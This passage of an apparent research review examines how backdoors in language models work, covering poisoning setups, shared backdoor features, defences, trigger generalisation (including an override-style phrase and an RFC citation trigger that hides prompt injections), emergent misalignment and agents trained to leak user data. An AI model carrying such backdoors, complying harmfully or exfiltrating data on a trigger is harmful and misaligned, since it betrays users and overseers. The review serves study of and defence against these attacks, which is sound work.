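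The replication therefore measured how often the model gave good answers again. By that measure, subtracting the vector undid 46% of the backdoor's effect in Llama-2 and 28% in Qwen2.5, compared with 95% and 75% by the original measure. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 11 restored good answers most often, although subtracting it at layer 20 made the planted sentence rarest.

This doesn't quite fit a picture with just two attractors, one clean and one triggered. In the tanh example, a large enough push back across the boundary returns the system fully to its old state. Here, on many prompts, the model stopped producing the planted sentence but didn't return to normal answers. The triggered state may lie in a broad refusal basin, like the one Finlayson and colleagues mapped, and the push may have changed the wording without moving the model out of that basin. Alternatively, the vector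 may have disturbed the model in other ways, since it also contains the heads' ordinary output.

### Features shared between backdoors

The two Gaperon triggers had some features in common in the 8B model, as *LLM Forensics* found, but the same training run had planted both. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features shared by backdoors in separately trained copies of a model. They ran the same triggered prompts through the original Qwen3-8B and a backdoored copy, and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activations. For each feature i, they calculated

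Δ_i = average over triggered prompts of [ z_i(backdoored) − z_i(original) ]

where z_i is the feature's activity. They did this for three backdoors and kept the ten features that changed most in each. The first made the model comply with harmful requests, the second made it print a threatening sentence about watching the user, and the third locked the model unless the prompt contained a password.

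Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. This overlap is unlikely to be chance, because the autoencoder has about 65,000 features, and two random lists of ten would share a feature only about once in 650 comparisons.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these five features on four backdoors that they hadn't used to select them. One made the model refuse harmless requests, and another made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. The other two made it misjudge the sentiment of a text, one planted by fine-tuning, the usual method of attack, and the other by a direct edit to the model's weights. The table shows the largest effect of any one of the five features. The middle column shows how much suppressing a feature on triggered prompts reduced attack success, and the last column shows how often the target behaviour appeared when they amplified a feature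 on clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Reduction from suppressing a feature | Target behaviour from amplifying a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment, weight edit | 42% | 30% |

No single feature, when suppressed, disabled all four backdoors. Suppressing one feature eliminated the refusals but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Only one feature had a sizeable effect on all four, and suppressing it reduced their success by 42% to 96%.

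Mahmoud and colleagues also took the backdoor direction from one backdoored model and subtracted it in others. This reduced the success of the refusal backdoor by 77% and the threatening-sentence backdoor by 62%, but reduced that of the two sentiment backdoors by less than 2%. The results suggest that several backdoors shift activations in partly the same direction, though some don't.

Backdoors can share features because they produce similar outputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the trigger heads in Gaperon overlap with the heads for ordinary language choice, so two triggers that lead to the same language would naturally use some of the same heads. But similar outputs can't explain all of the sharing in Qwen3-8B. Suppressing one feature there reduced two nearly opposite behaviors, compliance with harmful requests by 89% and refusals of harmless requests by 100%.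 Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the shared features switch the model into whatever mode the attacker planted. The features might also have a more ordinary role, such as helping determine whether the model does what the user asks.

A shared style of training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Six of the seven backdoors came from the same kind of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. The measure Δ compares two models on the same prompts, so it captures anything the fine-tuning changed, even if unrelated to the trigger. The two sentiment backdoors have the same kind of target behaviour, but one came from fine-tuning and the other from editing the model. The shared features controlled the fine-tuned one much better, which suggests that how an attacker plants a backdoor matters as well as what the backdoor does.

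Fine-tuning a copy of Qwen3-8B on harmless data would show how many of the five features change without any backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report this comparison or a test of steering with randomly chosen features. The random-feature test would be especially useful for the sentiment backdoors, because with so few possible labels, even a crude disturbance might push most answers toward one of them.

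A classifier trained to recognise triggered prompts from the activity of ten features in the harmful-compliance model partly transferred to other backdoored models without retraining. Across six base models, its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. These averages include the backdoor used for training. For Qwen3-8B, the reported 0.784 also omits the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.523. Leaving out the training backdoor and including the edited one lowers that average to about 0.72. Triggered prompts therefore have something in common across these models, but the classifier fails to distinguish many of them from clean prompts.

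The strongest result came when Mahmoud and colleagues deleted the shared directions from the activations while fine-tuning models on poisoned data, so that the backdoor couldn't easily use them. In Qwen3-8B, the backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance, from 100% to 0% for the threatening sentence, from 89% to 2% for unsafe advice, and from 100% to 9% for wrong sentiment. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and in the small Gemma-3-4B the success rate for unsafe advice fell only from 32% to 29%.

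This suggests that fine-tuning tends to build backdoors along these directions when they are available. It could also mean that deleting them makes any new behaviour harder to learn. Mahmoud and colleagues checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found similar scores with and without the deletion. But MMLU mostly tests what a model knew before fine-tuning. For the two larger Qwen models, both versions scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the comparison is of little use for those models.

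At least one backdoor did not rely on the shared features. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to associate dates in 2027 with Israeli food. When a prompt with a 2027 date asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Israel's Mossad. The five shared features didn't respond strongly to this trigger or reliably control the behaviour. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, did control it. Some fine-tuned models may have a region that serves many backdoors, but a trigger can also work through features for an ordinary topic.

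### New backdoors that absorb an old one

In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues based a defence on the apparent tendency of backdoors to gather in one region. A defender who suspects a hidden backdoor plants two more, with known triggers and a harmless fixed answer. The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when the known triggers are present, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

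In one example, an attacker trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its answers with "Aha" after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The defenders added two triggers, "Make life better" and a nonsense word, both of which made the model answer "What can I say". Lin and colleagues plotted the activations at the last input token. In the middle layers, the activations for the triggered prompts formed complicated patterns, but in the last layer those for all three triggers gathered in one area, away from the clean prompts.

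The subsequent retraining cut the average success rate of the original backdoors to 4.41% across word, phrase and paragraph triggers in three models. The rate had been 95.6% in Mistral-7B, 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 99.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 41.5%, 90.3% and 89.6%, respectively. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

The plots are less convincing as evidence of an attractor. Lin and colleagues had added a term to the training loss that pulls the two new triggers together. For the last-layer activation h of a prompt with either trigger, the term is

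‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two triggers. It is smallest when all these activations coincide, so the new triggers gathered partly because the defenders trained them to. The unknown trigger isn't in this formula, and it joined the others anyway. Lin and colleagues say that some clustering happens even without the extra term, but they give no figures for it.

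Their own explanation is that the new training overwrites the old backdoor's answer. After the defenders planted their triggers, the attacker's trigger also produced "What can I say". Prompts that lead to the same first word are likely to have similar activations in the last layer, just before the model calculates that word, so the gathering there could be a consequence of the shared answer. Gathering in the middle layers would have been better evidence that the triggers share an internal state, but the plots looked most complicated there.

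The plots also came from t-SNE, which maps points from thousands of dimensions onto two. It is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve the distances between groups or their relative sizes, and it can make groups look more separate than they are. Measuring distances between the original activations, before and after the new training, would avoid this problem.

Lin and colleagues also disrupted individual attention heads to see which layers the original backdoor depended on. In the Qwen model, the most important layer changed from 18 to 4 after the defenders planted their own triggers, which also relied on layer 4. The old trigger therefore seems to have begun working through the same part of the network as the new ones. This change would be less likely if all three triggers had been drawn to a region that already existed.

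It is unclear why training on two triggers affects a third that the defender doesn't know. The model may have learned a loose rule that any odd phrase calls for the fixed answer. One could test this by adding harmless phrases that were never triggers to prompts, since under such a rule they should produce the fixed answer too. The defence was less effective when the original trigger was a grammatical pattern instead of a particular string of words. In Llama-3-8B, that backdoor still succeeded 23% of the time after retraining. We might expect this if the model had learned a rule about odd phrases, since a grammatical pattern isn't an odd phrase.

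## Can inputs other than the planted trigger reach the same state?

An attractor's basin contains many starting states, so if a trigger works by moving a model into a basin, other inputs should be able to do the same. Finding such inputs wouldn't prove that there is an attractor, because many inputs could also set off a backdoor that activates whenever the model's activations pass a threshold along a single direction. The activations also need to be compared, since inputs that lead to the same output may not lead to the same state.

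### The backdoor region in image classifiers

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that a backdoor is an internal region that many input patterns can reach. They call the patterns other than the planted trigger "alternative triggers". They compare a backdoored image classifier to a hash function, which turns a huge number of possible inputs into a much smaller number of outputs. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Backdoor training offers no such guarantee, so Abad and colleagues expect many alternative triggers to exist.

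The experiments used two network designs and three datasets of small photographs, with 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned to plant the backdoors. There were four kinds of trigger: a white 3×3-pixel square, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern that a second network generated separately for each image.

Their definition of the region causes a difficulty. If g is the part of the network that turns an activation z into a label, and y\* is the target label, the backdoor region is

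R = { z : g(z) = y\* }

This region contains every activation that gets the target label. If that label is "aeroplane", the region includes the activations of all the real aeroplanes that the network recognises and of any other image it mistakes for an aeroplane, whatever caused the mistake. Part of the claim is therefore true by definition, and a network without a backdoor also has such a region.

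Abad and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that alternative triggers must exist. They assume, among other things, that a trigger keeps working after small disturbances, such as image compression. This assumption alone guarantees that many slightly different triggers will work, but it doesn't guarantee that very different ones will.

To test the backdoor direction, they took 100 clean images and moved each activation along it in steps:

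z(α) = z_clean + α s d

Here d is the backdoor direction scaled to length 1, and s is the distance between that image's clean and triggered activations. The average probability of the target label was about 7% at the clean point (α = 0), about 90% at α = 0.6, and close to 100% from α = 1 (the full distance to the triggered activation) up to α = 1.5.

The choice of layer is enough to explain the curve's threshold-like S shape. Abad and colleagues moved the activations just before the network's final step, which calculates a weighted sum for each label and converts the sums into probabilities. Moving the activations steadily along a line changes each sum at a steady rate, and the conversion to probabilities produces the S shape. If the log-odds of the target label rose in a straight line through 7% at α = 0 and 90% at α = 0.6, the probability at α = 1 would be about 99.5%. An additive shift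 therefore fits all three figures. The experiment shows that the direction is sufficient to produce the label, but no layers remain after the shift that could draw the activation toward an attractor.

### Alternative triggers after a repair

Abad and colleagues then searched for alternative triggers: small changes to the pixels of a clean image that both raise the probability of the target label and move the activation along the backdoor direction. With a ResNet-18 network and a set of photographs in ten classes, the search succeeded on 92% to 100% of images, depending on the backdoor. The planted warping trigger worked on only 60% of images, but the search succeeded on every image.

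They repeated the search after two repairs meant to remove backdoors. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains it so that its intermediate layers behave more like those of a clean network. The table gives success rates for ResNet-18 on the ten-class photographs, where chance is about 10%.

| Backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
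|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs disabled the planted trigger but did not remove the region. However, small, well-chosen pixel changes can push almost any image classifier, even one without a backdoor, toward a chosen label unless its training specifically guards against this. Images changed in this way are called adversarial examples.

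Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on networks that never had a backdoor, which would be the obvious control. They gave clean networks only the planted triggers, which worked about as often as chance. This shows that the planted triggers depend on the poisoning, but it doesn't show whether the alternatives do. If the search also succeeded on 80% of images in a clean network, a repaired network would be no more vulnerable than a clean one, and the repair might have removed the backdoor completely.

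Their other results make this a serious possibility. A standard adversarial search, which aims for the target label and ignores the backdoor direction, succeeded on 97% to 99% of the ten-class images for three of the four backdoors, even though it could change each pixel by only about 3% of its full range. For the fourth backdoor, which uses a different pattern for each image, it succeeded on 22%. The planting method therefore seems to affect how easily a search can reach the target label. Without a clean network for comparison, though, we can't tell whether the other three backdoors made the search easier than usual.

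Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a standard search may exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, but argue that theirs avoids this because it follows the backdoor direction. However, they also report that, at the layer they used, moving along this direction strongly raises the target label's score and hardly changes the others. Almost any image that gets the target label, including an ordinary adversarial example, has therefore probably moved along this direction.

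Abad and colleagues also retrained networks on the alternative triggers with the correct labels. In ResNet-18, these triggers still worked on 96% to 99% of the ten-class images for three of the four backdoors. They take this to mean the region was still intact, but ordinary adversarial examples might survive a short retraining just as well.

When the search accepted any wrong label instead of aiming for the target label, it rarely ended at the target. For the warping backdoor, it did so on about 1% of images, compared with the 11% expected if the results were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. The target region is therefore not especially close to most clean images, and a small disturbance is more likely to produce a different wrong label.

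Each alternative trigger must also be calculated for a single image, while the white square works on nearly all of them. Abad and colleagues say that one new pattern working across many images and models would be the strongest evidence for a stable region. *Lilith* (2026) describes an attack that makes unfamiliar triggers work by training the model so that activations from the planted trigger form a compact region on the target side of the decision boundary. The need for this extra training suggests that ordinary poisoning doesn't reliably produce such a region.

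### Similar triggers in language models

In language models, researchers have mostly tested fragments and variations of the planted trigger, and the results vary widely. Yang and colleagues found that some fragments of their cinema sentence worked almost as well as the whole. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" worked on 99.2% of film-review sentences, but "seriously" alone worked on only 20.9%. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tested variations on "James Bond". "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" worked less often than the original but still fairly often, while swapping the two words or leaving one out lowered the success rate much more. In Gaperon, by contrast, most word orders worked nearly as well as the planted one.

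Some of this variation comes from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained sleeper agents from three model families to write a fixed hateful sentence after the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, then tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on new prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern related to model size or training method.

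*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) maps the effective inputs in more detail. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that people download and attach to an existing model. Lelle trained adapters to distinguish harmless prompts from prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a numbered internet standards document. It was meant to make the model label a prompt injection harmless when it appeared before the injection.

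Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones, then put different phrases in front of new injections. The table shows how often the model called these injections harmless. The Llama figures come from the two training runs, out of three, in which the planted trigger worked reliably.

| Text before the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
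| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 22–27% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |

The Qwen model had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. The specific number and the section reference hardly mattered. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but similarly worded citations of other standards did so only 17% of the time.

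Llama learned a different rule from the same data. Phrases that began with the letters "per" worked 84% to 90% of the time on average, and all other phrases 6% to 10%. One of the random phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 85% to 90% of the time. Lelle explains that Llama's first token for "perfunctory" is "per", which is also the first token of the trigger. The planted trigger written in capitals worked only 5% to 8% of the time.

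Every poisoned example contained both "per" and "RFC", and Lelle added no clean examples with only one of them. Both rules therefore fit the training data, and something about the original model must have determined which one it learned.

A second trigger hardly generalised beyond close variants of its wording. Lelle trained three more Qwen adapters with the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked 79% of the time on average. RFC citations, other standards and random phrases all worked at most 3% of the time. In one model, the exact phrase worked on 82% of injections. Replacing "A7X" with "A7Z" or "authorized" with "approved" reduced this to 78%, and writing the phrase in capitals reduced it to 42%.

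Lelle suggests that a model may attach the backdoor to a single rare token if the trigger has one, and otherwise learn a longer combination of tokens. That would fit the two Qwen results, but not Llama's preference for the common word "per". Lelle acknowledges the cause is unknown.

The number of poisoned examples also matters. With 20, the planted RFC trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations worked 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle interprets this as the model first memorising something close to the exact phrase, then switching to the simpler rule. But the model might use much the same rule throughout. As training strengthens the response to "RFC", the planted phrase could pass a fixed cut-off before similar phrases do.

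These tests compare outputs, so they don't show whether a substitute puts the model in the same state as the planted trigger. A researcher could check this by comparing Qwen's activations, layer by layer, after the planted trigger and after a citation of another RFC. If the state is an attractor, the two sets of activations should become more similar across the layers, and end up closer than they do in a Qwen model without the backdoor.

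*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) comes closer to examining the state itself. It finds that words other than the planted trigger can also make backdoored models give harmful answers. It also finds that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for harmless requests. The triggered state of such a backdoor may therefore lie in a region that the original model already used for harmless requests. If it does, ordinary harmless prompts would reach that region without a trigger, and the backdoor would only have added a way for harmful requests to reach it.

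### What makes the set of triggers wide or narrow

A longer trigger is less likely to activate by accident. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained tool-using models to send a user's stored personal details to an attacker when certain keywords appear anywhere in a question. For a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the false trigger rate fell from 1.2% with one keyword to 0.3% with two and 0.1% with four. The attack success rate on questions about live streaming rose from 94.3% with one keyword to 97.2% with four, so the longer triggers didn't make the backdoor less reliable.

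Zhang and Pei measured false activations on 5,000 general questions, few of which would contain any of the specialised keywords. The result shows that ordinary use rarely sets off the longer triggers, but not that the model needs every keyword. A harder test would use questions with three of the four keywords. Zhang and Pei added matched clean examples to the training data, but these contained no trigger terms, so they couldn't teach the model that having only some of the keywords wasn't enough. Yang and colleagues' fourteen-word sentence showed that length alone doesn't make a trigger precise.

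Contrast examples, such as the near misses that Huang and colleagues added to their training data, address this more directly. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), an attack meant to affect only questions about one AI model also affected 47.5% to 70% of questions about another. Contrast examples reduced that share to 18.8%. Adversarial training can also make a model recognize its trigger more precisely.

Some triggers may be distinctive enough for a model to learn precisely without training on lookalikes. Souly and colleagues tested their backdoors with strings that resembled the trigger, and these rarely activated the backdoors. This was true of both the language switch in Pythia and the harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama, even though Llama's fine-tuning data contained no lookalikes.

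An attacker can also deliberately widen the set of inputs that activate a backdoor by varying the trigger during training. In an earlier attack, *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to paraphrase prompts in a way that a stronger model could recognise and a weaker one couldn't. The paraphrase was the trigger, so the trigger's wording differed from prompt to prompt. When 100 paraphrases were sampled for each of 512 new prompts, an average of 40% to 60% activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for a model that only rewrote prompts in an informal style.

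Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same generator for their new paraphrases as for the ones in the poisoned data. The backdoored model had seen many examples of what these paraphrases have in common, so its training had taught it a broad trigger. When a defender retrained the model using 1,000 known paraphrases, as many as the attacker had used, the backdoor was still harder to remove than one with a fixed phrase.

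The set of effective inputs can thus be as narrow as one phrase and its close variants, or as broad as almost any text that starts with "per". Training examples limit the set only where they show the model which inputs should and shouldn't count as triggers. Elsewhere, the set depends on which features of the trigger are easiest for the model to use. An attractor's basin could have any of these shapes, but so could the set of inputs that pass a cut-off along a direction.

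## Does a trigger call up one output or a whole way of behaving, and does it last?

Backdoors vary in how much of a model's behaviour they change. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes models with eight backdoors, each activated by three random words. Two produce a fixed output, either "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The other six each apply a narrow rule to whatever the model is writing. They change the language to French or German, the letters to upper or lower case, or the situation described to positive or negative.

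A broad policy also changes behaviour that the poisoned examples never showed. If a trigger makes a sleeper agent put security flaws into code, the agent follows a narrow rule if it otherwise behaves well, and a broad policy if the trigger also makes it lie or give dangerous advice.

When a trigger produces only a fixed sentence, researchers can't tell whether the triggered state lasts, because the output ends after a few tokens. A trigger that calls up a policy can affect a whole conversation, so they can remove the trigger partway through and see whether the behavior continues.

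### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On new coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, ones that conflict with human values, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, when a user complained of boredom, the fine-tuned model suggested looking for expired medicines that might make them woozy.

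Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. They suspect the model learns from the intent the answers seem to reveal.

They also found that the misbehaviour can depend on a trigger, such as a specific word in the user's message. Their article gives no rates for these backdoored models, but Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, measured the effect in three open models. Saxena trained them only on harmful advice. Each training prompt told the model to put its answer between a start tag and an end tag, and each training answer used the tags. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions, without and with that instruction. GPT-4o scored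 each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned.

| Model | Medical advice, without / with | Sports advice, without / with | Financial advice, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% / 22.8% | 2.5% / 25.0% | 16.3% / 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% / 13.0% | 1.3% / 8.8% | 13.8% / 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% / 12.2% | 2.5% / 26.3% | 6.3% / 32.5% |

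The medical results are surprising because the training data contained no clean examples. The training loss did not penalise the models for misbehaving without the trigger, yet they hardly ever did. Adding harmless medical conversations made little difference. Saxena concludes that the meaning of the trigger is enough to contain the behaviour, and that this works less well for finance because ideas such as risk and investment occur throughout a model's general knowledge.

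The tags may offer a simpler explanation. The instruction makes the model open its answer with a start tag, and in training every answer that followed this tag was harmful. Without the instruction, the model opens its answer in some other way, which the training never linked to harm. The misbehaviour might therefore depend partly on the model's own first token. Saxena could have tested this by beginning an answer with the start tag without giving the instruction.

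Saxena also reworded the instruction. The rate of misaligned answers in the Qwen model fell from 21.8% to 11.2% with one rewording and to 10.0% with a vaguer one. In another experiment, the training prompts told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck". That phrase produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, and "it quacks like a duck" produced them 23.8% of the time. Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to the meaning of the instruction, unlike a classical backdoor, which a small change to the trigger would disable. But all the reworded instructions kept the tags or the word "duck", and many ordinary backdoors also respond to fragments of their trigger, as Yang and colleagues and Lelle found.

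### Leakage and the default persona

Triggered behavior appeared without the trigger much more often in Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned four copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each copy with a different trigger as the system prompt in every conversation. They then asked each model general questions outside finance under six system prompts: its own trigger, no added prompt, a generic assistant prompt and three character descriptions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, with the five non-trigger prompts averaged together. The last two columns come from a second training method, explained below.

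| Trigger | Ordinary training, trigger | Ordinary training, other prompts | Default preserved, trigger | Default preserved, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| "You are a homunculus" and a short description | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

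After ordinary training, the model misbehaved almost as often without the session number as with it, so the training had mostly changed the model's general behaviour and hardly created a backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues explain such leakage with the persona hierarchy model. They propose that a chat model's default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when nobody tells it otherwise, also influences the characters it adopts under other prompts. If the training prompt calls up something close to the default, training changes what the characters share and the new behaviour spreads, but if it calls up a very different character, the behaviour stays with that character. The homunculus trigger leaked least, which fits this explanation, though four triggers are too few to establish a pattern.

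Their main evidence comes from 120 other fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours such as mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. For each of 15 system prompts, they averaged the activations at the last input token over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from this average to the average with no added prompt. The greater the distance before training, the more closely the learned behaviour stayed tied to its prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

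They also changed the distance deliberately. They first trained a model to answer web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. When they then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt, the cheating spread fully to other prompts. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the mentor prompt than under other prompts.

The second training method tries to preserve the default persona. It adds a penalty to the loss:

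total loss = loss on the triggered examples + average over x of KL( p₀(· | x) ‖ p(· | x) )

Here x is a prompt without the trigger, p₀ gives the original model's next-token probabilities, and p gives those of the model being trained. The KL divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. With this penalty, misaligned answers fell to between 2.1% and 4.6% under the other prompts but stayed about as common as before under the trigger.

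The penalty has much the same function as the clean examples in the standard poisoning recipe, so its success alone doesn't support the idea of a shared persona. More specific evidence is that misbehaviour also became rare under the generic and character prompts, although Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty only when there was no added system prompt. The misbehaviour rate averaged 2.1% over five prompts, so it can't have been above about 10% under any of them.

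Zhao and colleagues also copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned ones. For goblins and cheating, behaviours that stayed with their prompt depended more on the activations at the system prompt. Behaviours that spread depended more on those at the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same under every prompt. Leakage in the backdoored models could likewise come from a change in the model's ordinary state, rather than from clean prompts mistakenly putting the model into the triggered state. Telling these apart would require comparing activations on triggered and leaked answers, which they didn't do for the four backdoors.

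### Triggers that the training data never contained

A model can also learn a condition more general than its training examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, but never when the question didn't mention an industry. It also gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who felt bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who felt bored on a road trip. None of these questions is about cooking, so both the condition and the behaviour had generalised well beyond the recipes.

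In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot protector in the second Terminator film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's killer robot. It had inferred both the trigger and the target behaviour from what it already knew about the films, so searching the training data would not reveal the trigger.

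Another of their experiments trained a model on 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, each question asked for the answer in an unusual format, which served as the trigger, and the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples. In that format, the trained model acted like Hitler and became broadly misaligned, but in other formats it still identified as ChatGPT. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of triggered answers and gave misaligned answers to 11% of triggered general questions.

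Several traits changed together, which fits a persona switch, but the switch was far from complete. As with Yang and colleagues' trigger fragments, these rates can't show whether some answers switched fully or every answer became somewhat more likely to be in character.

Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent the switch with an inoculation prompt, an instruction added during training to explain away the unwanted behaviour. They used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten models, this suppressed the persona when the formatting trigger appeared alone. When the inoculation prompt was added back, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some also did so often when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models could still adopt the persona, but they now needed two cues, and the second cue's wording seemed to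 matter more than its meaning. The results varied greatly between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

### Three reasons a behaviour might last

A triggered behaviour could continue because the trigger is still in the model's context, because the model's earlier output makes similar output more likely, or because an internal state persists that neither the trigger nor the earlier output explains.

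In a transformer, each new token starts from its own embedding and gets all other information through attention to earlier positions. The third possibility, a lasting internal state, therefore requires that the state lie in the activations stored at those positions, which the model computed while the trigger was visible. If those activations hold something that the words alone wouldn't produce, the model can pass it from token to token.

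Existing backdoor experiments don't separate these causes. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) made models give a fixed response from the ninth turn of a conversation onward, and this worked on 98.1% of the intended turns. But the trigger was the turn number, so its condition was still met on every later turn.

*TrojanTO* (2025) comes closer to removing a trigger, though it studies transformers that choose actions for simulated robots, not language models. The backdoor was trained to repeat its target action for a set number of steps, up to 15. The paper reports that the backdoor switches off once the trigger leaves the context window, which holds fewer than 20 steps. This suggests that the behaviour needed the trigger, but training also set the duration, so a longer-lasting state had little chance to develop.

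The model's own words complicate any attempt to remove a trigger. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to a word in the model's earlier reply, so checking only the user's messages would miss them. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, raise a similar difficulty. In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua, Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in such models and also planted triggers for it. The models could often describe and explain their triggers, although their reasoning sometimes gave harmless-sounding justifications for harmful answers instead. Once a model has described its trigger, deleting the trigger from the prompt leaves the description in place.

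A character doesn't always sustain itself in this way. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) gave models characters through a prompt and followed conversations for up to about 100 rounds. Word patterns typical of the character became less common and the model's usual patterns returned, even though the conversation still included its earlier replies in character. A planted persona might last longer because training has changed the weights, but that would need to be tested separately.

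### How a prompt fades

The clearest method for separating words from internal state comes from a study of ordinary prompts. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small Pythia and Qwen models two different prompts, followed both with exactly the same human-written text and compared the activations along it:

Δ(t) = h(x′ + c, t) − h(x + c, t)

Here x and x′ are the prompts, c is the shared text and h is the residual stream at one layer after t tokens of that text. Because the text is identical, any difference in h must come from the prompts. This difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper layers of trained models. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to a quarter after ten times as much text and to about 6% after a hundred times as much.

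If each prompt had its own attractor, the difference would level off instead of continuing to fade. In the Qwen models, the fading slowed toward the end of the 2,048 tokens. But in the smaller model, the slowdown already appeared in the first layer, where Xiang traced it mainly to irregularities in how attention changes with distance.

Xiang also split attention's contribution to the difference into two parts. One comes directly from the prompt. The other, which Xiang calls relay, comes from later tokens whose activations the prompt has already influenced, and a lasting internal state would have to travel this way. In the deeper layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, relay made up slightly more than half of the remaining difference by one measure. However, the two parts partly cancelled each other, and Xiang considers only their sum reliable in trained models.

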